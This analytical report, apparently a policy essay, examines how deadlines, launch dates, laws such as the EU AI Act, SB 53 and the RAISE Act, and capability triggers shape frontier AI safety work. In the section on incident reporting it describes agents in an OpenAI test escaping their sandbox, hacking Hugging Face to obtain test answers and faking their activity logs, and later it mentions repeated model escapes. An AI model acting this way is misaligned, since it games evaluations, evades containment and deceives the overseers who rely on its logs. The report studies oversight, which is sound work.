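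The framework deadline may have displaced some of this continuing work, because the people best able to write a framework are probably those who test models and plan safeguards. But writing one may also have led a company to assign that testing and planning to someone for the first time. Without staffing figures, either effect is possible, and the effect may have differed between a company with 30 safety specialists and one with two.

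OpenAI's Astra model gives a rare view of a framework in use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Reaching the threshold required stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

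OpenAI did this while preparing to go public, when it had a strong reason to please customers. The framework therefore seems to have influenced a costly decision. But OpenAI had published the first version of the framework five months before the Seoul summit, so the case is not evidence that the Paris deadline led to lasting work.

### Changes after the deadline

Five of the twelve companies had not issued a new version of their framework by September 2026, and four of those five had published their first version within a week of the summit. These companies may have paid less attention to their frameworks over time, but outsiders could not distinguish this from a company reviewing its framework every month and finding nothing to change.

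Some revisions weakened commitments. Zhu compared successive versions from seven companies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. About 75% of these changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. With these additions included, weakened or removed commitments made up just under half of all changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some of the additions from 2025, such as new sections on harmful manipulation and on models whose goals differ from their developers' intentions.

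Zhu's classification depends heavily on judgement. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled disputed cases, and no second person coded the texts independently. Changes that both strengthened and weakened a text counted as weakenings. Other language models checked a sample and also found mostly weakenings, but they applied rules Zhu had written.

Some changes are plain without any coding:

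- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of AI research running at twice its 2020 to 2024 speed. It later removed the number and referred only to "historical rates".
- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve, explaining that it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations.
- By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with a new text under the same version number. The old text covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones, while the new text covered only those that exceeded them.

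The xAI changes are the most troubling. According to Stelling and colleagues, the February draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cybersecurity when it came out in July. The final framework, published in August, dropped these thresholds. Zhu found no published explanation for this or any other revision by the company, although the Seoul text required companies to explain changes in their approach. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were poor measures of danger, and a draft is open to change.

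Companies that did explain their revisions left out a lot. The revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 significant changes. Readers could not fully identify 64% of these changes from the explanations, and for 30% the explanation did not mention even the general subject. Companies were less open about weakenings, and did not fully identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the staff who write such summaries may be more interested in what they have added.

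These changes are to written commitments. A company might delete a detailed promise and keep the same team running the same tests, but the weaker text gives the team less to cite when a manager wants to reassign its members.

### OpenAI's four-year alignment goal

In July 2023, OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment* gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems that are much more capable than people to do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It presented the work as an addition to its existing safety research, so the project as described would not take effort away from that research.

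The promise of computing power was smaller than it may sound, because it was a share of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in 2023, promises 20 to one team and then doubles its total every year. Even if the company keeps its promise in full, the team's share falls to 10% in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026.

The team lasted less than a year. It published research on whether weaker models could supervise stronger ones, but in May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. The company then broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune (2024)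 reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

If these accounts are accurate, the displaced work also had a deadline, but it was four years away and had no public milestones. A manager who refused a request for computing power in early 2024 would therefore not miss a target that year. A product launch a few weeks later was harder to postpone.

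Personal and political conflicts may also have contributed to the break-up, since Sutskever had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Leike and the unnamed sources had only a partial view of the company's needs, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power it gave the team. The original four-year deadline is July 2027, but the team that accepted it no longer exists.

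### Launch dates and testing time

A launch date is also a deadline, and managers quickly feel the penalties for missing it, such as lost sales and attention going to a competitor. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, the Washington Post (2024) reported that OpenAI compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May 2024 launch date. Some employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

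*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Two years later, some had only days to test new models, and some had less than a week for o3. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Time is only a rough measure of how well a company tests. Suppose testers find half of the remaining serious faults each week. Cutting testing from four weeks to one would then raise the share of faults that reach users from about 6% to 50%. But if automation lets testers do four weeks' work in one, the shorter test lets no more faults through. To tell which has happened, outsiders would need to know how many serious faults were found only after release, and how many of those a longer test would have caught.

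Automated tests can also run thousands of known attacks overnight, but people may need weeks to think of a new one. The Financial Times reported that some dangerous abilities in GPT-4 emerged only after two months of testing. A fixed launch date is therefore most likely to shorten the search for unfamiliar dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that companies were already weak in this area, with none scoring above 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk.

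Both newspapers relied largely on people who were unhappy with the process, and staff who thought the testing was adequate had less reason to contact a reporter. But OpenAI did not dispute in its replies that testing periods had become shorter, and a representative of its safety testing team told the Washington Post that the GPT-4o schedule was not the best way to do the testing. So the evidence of rushed work is reasonably strong in that case. The evidence of harm is weaker, because neither newspaper identified an accident that more testing would have prevented.

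Companies sometimes give testing more time. OpenAI ran additional evaluations of Astra after it first suspected that the model might reach the Critical threshold. Anthropic overran its three-month testing interval in 2024 to get better results. Both companies had already written down what the tests were supposed to establish, which may have made the extra time easier to justify.

### Anthropic's dated goals

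On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published its first Frontier Safety Roadmap, which set public dated goals, together with version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which relaxed some of its other commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called on Anthropic to reverse what they saw as a retreat from its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. They criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on similar grounds, noting that some companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did.

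Zhu traced 86 significant changes in Anthropic's revision, more than in any other revision he examined. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. The company explained at length why it had loosened commitments to act alone, but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Dropping this standing duty was much less noticeable than missing a date would have been.

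The dated goals did not necessarily replace the list. Anthropic may have continued the work under another name, and the goals address different problems, such as security research and data retention. A promise to pause also specifies what will happen if the safety work is not ready, which a dated goal can't do.

The goals have had mixed results. Anthropic finished its data retention report three days early, which shows slight bunching. It postponed its research on extreme security so that staff could do more useful work, which was an attempt to avoid displacement. It also stopped running one of its new checks within three weeks of the target date, a possible example of decay. Outsiders know about all three cases because Anthropic reported them. The company has also published a marked-up copy of every later revision of its policy, which makes new changes much easier to find than those of February.

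### Bringing the encryption switch forward

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography to protect national security systems. Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and digital signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, urged organisations to speed up the move "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

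Three days later, two of them, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced that they were bringing their own switch forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards.

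The companies did not say which methods were weak. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes advice from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. These two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

Most of the organisations in earlier cases moved their deadlines back, but Anthropic and OpenAI brought this one forward after learning that the danger was greater than they had thought. The task suits a deadline for some of the same reasons as the Year 2000 repairs did. However, the Year 2000 fault would occur on a known day, whereas an attacker could discover these weaknesses at any time. Finishing in March would therefore be better than finishing in June, and a team that waits until the last permitted week loses some of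 the benefit.

The shorter schedule could displace other security work. The companies have less than seven months. In the same statement, they say they are also tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks on cryptography. All three tasks probably need some of the same specialists. Anthropic also has a July 2027 target for a list of ordinary security improvements, so it has two large projects due within weeks of each other.

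Whether the faster switch is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves. Suppose the old encryption causes 3 units of expected harm a month, and a hurried switch causes 60 units more harm through neglected security work than a gradual one would. Bringing the switch forward by one year would prevent 36 units of harm, which is less than the 60 added, while bringing it forward by two years would prevent 72. The companies' phrase "several years" suggests the longer period, and their discovery suggests that the monthly harm is higher than they had assumed. On those assumptions, it would be reasonable to accept some displacement of security work, though the companies could reduce it by hiring more engineers or postponing product work instead.

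It is too early to look for bunching or decay. The main risk after the switch is that systems nobody put on the list will keep the old encryption long after the companies declare the job finished. Outsiders can test which encryption a company's public servers accept, much as researchers counted vendors on websites after the GDPR. But they can't inspect the internal systems that store model weights, and the joint statement contains no promise to report when those have switched.

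## AI laws, their start dates and their recurring duties

Anthropic and OpenAI could bring their encryption switch forward because they had chosen the date. Changing a date in a law requires passing another law, as the European Union did in July 2026, days before major duties in its AI Act were due to begin. The AI laws in California and New York also have start dates, but most of their duties recur on a schedule or begin after an event such as the release of a new model.

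### The European timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, such as documenting a model and, for the most powerful ones, assessing severe risks. According to *Article 113*, the Act's timetable as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article on fines for these developers applied only from the general start date, 2 August 2026, so for a year the European Commission couldn't enforce these duties with fines.

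Other duties cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of how people use it, as with remote biometric identification, or because it is a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks such as bias, errors and attacks by outsiders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties.

| Rule | Original start | Start under the 2026 regulation |
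|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
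| Duties for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Frontier AI companies gained no extra time for their duties on severe risks, because the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates.

The regulation also weakened companies' standing duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The high-risk duties are only delayed, whereas the stricter training duty has no return date.

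### Keeping or moving a date when standards are late

The EU said a main reason for the postponement was that standards were late. Standards turn the Act's broad requirements into technical instructions, and regulators presume that a company following an official standard complies with the law. Member states had also been late in setting up the authorities that oversee the rules. The EU concluded that keeping the original date would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and could greatly increase costs.

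Some companies could not have complied, because certain high-risk systems need an outside assessment that only assessors designated under the Act can carry out. Other companies would have had to guess what the standards would require, write documents to match, and perhaps rewrite them later. A deadline in those conditions can produce a lot of paperwork and a last-minute rush but little protection for the public.

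The regulation lets some assessors already approved under product safety laws do this work for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin, so these assessors have their own deadline to meet if companies are to have assessors available that summer.

However, postponing the EU AI Act's deadline for high-risk systems penalised companies that had prepared. The original Act encouraged providers of these systems to begin complying early, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* notes. Providers that did so paid for work their competitors could put off, much as small American companies had when the SEC postponed its Sarbanes-Oxley deadlines.

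The timing of the change made this worse. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that governments approved it in the EU Council only on 29 June. A careful company therefore had to keep preparing for the August deadline for seven months after the proposal.

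Whether it was right to postpone the duties depends on how much harm they would have prevented. Suppose that complying before the standards exist costs a company 10 units, with a 50% chance that it must later redo work costing 6. The expected cost is 13, compared with 8 if the company waits for the standards, so waiting saves 5. If early compliance would prevent 1 unit of harm to the public each month, a 16-month delay allows 16 units of harm, which is more than it saves, and the date should stay. If early compliance would prevent only 0.2 units a month, the delay allows 3.2 units of harm and is worthwhile. A company that bears none of the harm prefers to wait in both cases.

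Some of the postponed work probably needed no standards. A company can test a recruitment system for bias, or decide which employees will oversee it, before official instructions exist. The EU could have kept the original date for these tasks and moved it only for those that depended on standards or outside assessors. Instead, it postponed the main high-risk requirements together, which is simpler for companies to follow but harder to justify by the shortage of standards alone.

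There is little evidence on how companies changed their preparations. The regulation's recitals, which explain its reasons, mention consultations in which companies and others asked for help with compliance, but include no figures on how many companies were ready. White & Case, a law firm that sells compliance advice, recommended that businesses update their compliance plans, but that doesn't show whether clients stopped work, slowed down or used the time to do the work better.

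Another postponement is possible if the standards are late again. The Commission's original proposal linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final text sets fixed dates and calls for the Commission to have supporting material ready "in due time". Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates if they believe the dates will hold.

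### Systems that reach the market first

The start date also determines which systems are exempt from the high-risk duties. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before that date, it can keep selling more units afterwards without meeting those duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Suppose two companies make similar recruitment software. One sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, and the other on 3 December. Only the second has to comply from the start. The two-day difference gives the first a lasting advantage, so companies have a reason to rush products to market in autumn 2027. Launches could bunch together as a result, and developers could shorten their testing to launch in time.

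The exemption also gives the first company a reason to leave its design alone. An improvement that makes the software fairer could count as a significant change and make all the duties apply. Organisations froze their computer systems before 2000 for a few months at most, but this incentive lasts as long as the company sells the product. One argument for the exemption is that redesigning every existing product at once would be expensive and could overwhelm the assessors.

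The loss of protection therefore lasts longer than the 16-month postponement. A system that first goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old date, but under the new one it can stay on the market unchanged for years without complying. In the earlier example, if half of the 0.2 units of monthly harm came from such systems and they stayed on sale for another five years, the delay would allow a further 6 units of harm. The total would be 9.2 units, more than the 5 that postponement saved, so postponement would no longer be worthwhile.

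### California's repeated duties

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It gives large frontier developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) several ongoing duties tied to dates or triggers. The text in AGORA sets them out.

A large developer must review its safety framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also comply with the framework, so the promises in it have legal force. The developer can still weaken those promises, but it must now explain why. xAI gave no explanation when it dropped its capability thresholds in 2025.

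A yearly minimum can replace a stricter voluntary schedule, as Microsoft's change from six-monthly to yearly discussions suggests. Less frequent reviews may be more thorough, but a framework could then go unreviewed for a year while models change every few months.

A frontier developer must also publish a report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. In that report, large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer partly controls when the duty applies.

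Linking the report to the release has an advantage over a yearly date, because the assessment must exist when the public is first exposed to the risk. But once managers announce a launch date, the report is due by then too, and it comes under the same pressures that shortened OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o.

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and internal use alone doesn't require a public report. Instead, every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may choose "another reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. On a three-month schedule, a company could use a new model internally for ten weeks and release it before the next summary was due.

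The law doesn't specify in detail what these summaries must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance and recommends that developers describe the model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards, and who is responsible for decisions. Without such a list, a developer could meet every quarterly deadline with a short, uninformative summary.

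In a year with three new models, California requires a large developer to complete one framework review, three model reports and four summaries. The work is spread over several dates, so the developer has less reason to take everyone off other duties at once and more reason to keep permanent staff for it. But specialists also stop monitoring models more often to write reports.

The January 2026 start date probably caused less disruption than the European one might have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American state proposals that became law were modest and mirror industry practice. Most of the largest developers already had frameworks and published test results, so the law made existing work compulsory. That limits both the rush to comply and how much the law can improve on what companies were already doing.

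### New York's shorter time limit

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also delayed enforcement until the Act's start date to give developers more time, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This delay offered less to companies that already complied with SB 53 than the European delay offered to providers facing new requirements.

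The main difference in timing is how soon developers must report incidents. New York requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. For the most urgent incidents, California allows only 24 hours.

With a short reporting deadline, officials learn of an incident while they can still help, but the engineers who know most about it may have to explain it while trying to contain it. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more, which makes it safer to send a brief notice first and the full account later.

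Large developers must also register with New York by 1 January. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That left companies 52 days, which should be enough to register but would be very little time for a company that also had to write its first safety framework.

### What the first filings show

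The public can read the frameworks and model reports that SB 53 requires, but not the quarterly summaries or incident reports, which California exempts from its public records law. New York also exempts incident reports from its records law. These exemptions may encourage companies to be frank and may keep details from attackers, but they make it hard for outsiders to see whether reports become less detailed over time.

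California's incident rule did not require a report in its clearest test so far. In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part and that agents faked parts of their activity logs. In August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

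Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The faked logs seem close to this description, since a test of hacking ability is not obviously designed to provoke deception. But the condition about catastrophic risk leaves a lot to judgement.

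New York's 72-hour limit might have made no difference. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the RAISE Act also covers loss of control and stolen model weights only when they result in death or injury. If an event falls outside the definition, neither a three-day nor a fifteen-day deadline would apply.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the hack and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate it. Mission Local says that the company restricted them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The disclosure gave the public far more information than SB 53 did, but on terms OpenAI chose.

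From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report for legislators and the governor with anonymised totals of the critical incidents it has reviewed. A low total could mean that there were few serious incidents, or that many fell outside the definition of a critical incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

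### Who checks after the start date

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had therefore planned for a shortage of assessors like the one the EU later faced.

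Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The fine alone would seldom justify delaying a profitable launch, though a company might care more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety promises.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and officials check what they claim. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Those choices could matter more than the yearly review date, since a company can review a vague framework on time every year without finding anything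 to correct.

California is now considering stronger checks. According to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026), OpenAI called in August 2026 for the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state safety standards, wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training and use. These are proposals, but the governor has already signed laws creating a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

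New York has been setting up its oversight close to the law's start date. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's new AI oversight office in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A small office can register companies but will find it harder to judge their risk assessments. Under the GDPR, better funding for German regulators mattered mainly for duties that require such judgement.

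The EU has given its AI Office stronger powers over some AI systems, especially those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a continuing breach, the five-year time limit on penalties starts only when the breach ends, so a company can still be penalised for a duty it has neglected for more than five years. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission should give the office enough permanent expert staff, but the regulation doesn't specify how many.

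New York's incident-reporting requirement will take effect on 1 January 2027, regardless of how many people the state has hired by then. Whether officials hear in 2028 about a hack like OpenAI's will depend on how the law defines an incident and whether anyone outside the company could notice one.

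## Other ways to time a frontier AI safety commitment

New York's time limit for reporting starts when an incident happens, while most of the European duties start on a calendar date. AI companies and legislators can also make a duty begin when a model reaches a set level of ability, require reports on a schedule, send inspectors unannounced, or have people monitor continuously. Each choice reduces some of the distortion a single date can cause but gives companies a different way to avoid the work.

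### A single date for a job that ends

A date works best for a finite job that outsiders can check, such as the Year 2000 repairs or the coming encryption switch. One test is whether the company could safely give the whole team other work the day after the deadline. It could mostly reassign engineers who have replaced the encryption on every listed system, but not the people who review misuse alerts.

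The main benefit of a date is that it limits delay. By itself, it doesn't reduce displacement or decay, and it often causes bunching. It can also leave companies that miss it with no further target, as the Paris deadline did. It would take little extra effort to list in advance what the finished work must contain and to set a second date for companies that miss the first.

### Triggers tied to what a model can do

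A company that sets a date for new safeguards has to guess when it will need them. Holden Karnofsky describes an alternative in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a particular dangerous ability, the company must delay releasing or further developing it until particular protections are in place. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged companies to adopt it, but he also discusses its weaknesses at length.

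His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines this person having a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

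People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can accept the same trigger-based commitment. Those who expect it soon will expect to need safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will expect to do little more than testing. A trigger can also keep some specialists on current work, because a company needn't move them to finish protections that no model needs yet.

But a trigger can also cause a rush. Strong protections take a long time to build, so a company approaching a trigger faces a deadline but doesn't know when it will come. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level.

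One remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and new safeguards take four months to build. A model could pass the trigger just after a test. Its score might then rise for three months before anyone noticed and for another four while engineers worked. The trigger should therefore be

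80 − (3 + 4) × 5 = 45

If scores rise by 10 points a month instead, the trigger falls to 10, which almost any model might pass. Testing monthly would raise the trigger to 30. To raise it further, the company has to build safeguards earlier or be willing to pause.

The design depends on measurement. Testers may underestimate a model if they don't prompt it skilfully or give it the right tools, and they may overestimate it if it has memorised answers to similar questions. Most tests are also easier than the real dangerous task, so a poor result can show that a model is far from the threshold, but a model that does well may still be below it.

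OpenAI had both a useful trigger and a late one in 2026. On 7 August, the company decided that its Astra model might have reached Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its framework. It then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the classification on 1 September, after further tests. The company therefore acted before it had proof, which is how a buffer should work.

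However, the hack of Hugging Face had already happened in July. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the agents involved ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company had not yet classified any model as Critical. Either its tests came too late, or the threshold didn't account for what a large group of agents could do together. The hack gave OpenAI a separate reason to tighten its controls in August, so that change can't be attributed to the trigger alone.

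Someone also has to act on the test result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees their decisions. Leaders can use this power to correct a mistaken test result or to explain away an inconvenient one.

A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it, as xAI did when it dropped the cybersecurity threshold that Grok 4 had exceeded. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, a few weeks before it confirmed that Astra had reached the top level. That revision may well make the rules stricter. To prevent abuse, a company could promise to apply any looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change.

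The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes the more drastic proposal that companies behave as though they had written their tripwires several years ago, when deceptive behaviour by an AI model might have seemed a good reason to stop. The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, so companies should pause. It usefully warns that thresholds can drift upwards, but nobody agreed to those tripwires, and anyone can invent a strict list in hindsight. Some early thresholds would also have been mistaken. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and protections of the time could look ill-conceived within another year or two.

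Competition also puts pressure on a trigger, because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Karnofsky therefore suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. Such a clause makes the commitment easier to accept but could release everyone from it at the most dangerous moment. OpenAI has suggested shared thresholds at which all developers would have to demonstrate safeguards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not defined the threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

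Karnofsky thinks triggers work best where a company can prevent a few distinct catastrophes. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may never cross a clear line, so a company may do better to watch for it and respond.

### A review before each new stage

A company can avoid some disputes about capability by tying its safety review to one of its own actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes such a system. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

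| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic detection of dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | The same training and detection, plus later investigation of misuse |

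A stage review holds the launch until testers finish, instead of making them finish by a fixed date. OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

Reviewing a model only before its release can be too late. Staff may give an internal model access to systems that no customer can reach, and researchers sometimes use larger set-ups than the public does. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues for a still earlier check, in which developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, where a model learns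 from rewards. OpenAI describes a full "safety case", like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Managers can still weaken a stage review by announcing a launch date before it, which gives the testers a deadline again. A company could also call a wide release a "limited preview", or treat a new model as a minor update to one that has already passed.

The evidence for stage reviews is encouraging but thin. It comes mostly from OpenAI, which designed the reviews after its models escaped their test environments, and the system is only weeks old. On the day OpenAI published its account, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 such escapes. A good record over the next year would be better evidence than the decision to hold back one model.

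### Rules that start when compliance is cheap

Legislators could also bring a law into force only once AI has made compliance cheap enough. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose this "automatability trigger" in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work of compliance, such as running safety tests and filing reports. The two lawyers usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, so the proposal is partly an attempt at compromise.

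Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The sample clause in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* would start the law one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a suitable automated test exists. The test must:

- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones
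- be available to every company the law covers, for at most $10,000 per model
- produce a summary that people can easily review

The summary matters more than the low error rates suggest. Suppose companies test 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. With error rates of 1%, the test would flag, on average, 9.9 of the dangerous models and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones. People would then have to work out which half of the flagged models were harmless.

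This design could reduce displacement, because specialists would spend fewer hours on paperwork. It could also help small companies, which have fewer staff to spare. It would not help with a law that makes developers wait six months before publishing a model, because automation can't shorten the wait.

AI may become able to help people make pathogens before it can run the test. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that their trigger could bring a rule into force too late. A government could also delay the law indefinitely by never declaring a test good enough. A final start date would limit both problems. For example, the law could take effect when the test exists or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first. If nobody had built the tool by then, companies would have to comply by hand.

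Nobody has tried the proposal, so its effects can only be predicted. OpenAI already uses teams of its own models to look for ways out of its isolated computers, which shows AI can do some of the testing. But the sample clause requires a tool that every company can afford, and the developer of the best models is likely to have such a tool long before its smaller rivals do.

### Reports that return on a schedule

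Recurring reports mainly address the decay in effort after a deadline, since a company that has to report again in three months can't treat the last report as the end of the job. California's SB 53 relies on recurring reports for internal use of models. The Sarbanes-Oxley reports show that a yearly duty can last for decades and become cheaper with practice.

The same practice can make reporting routine. Staff can copy the previous edition, change the dates and confirm that nothing important has happened, and outsiders may not notice.

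Comparing editions of a framework helps readers judge progress to some extent. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it is still in the "early stages" of working out how to assess harmful manipulation by its models. If it uses the same phrase in several later versions, readers will have reason to ask what it has done in the meantime.

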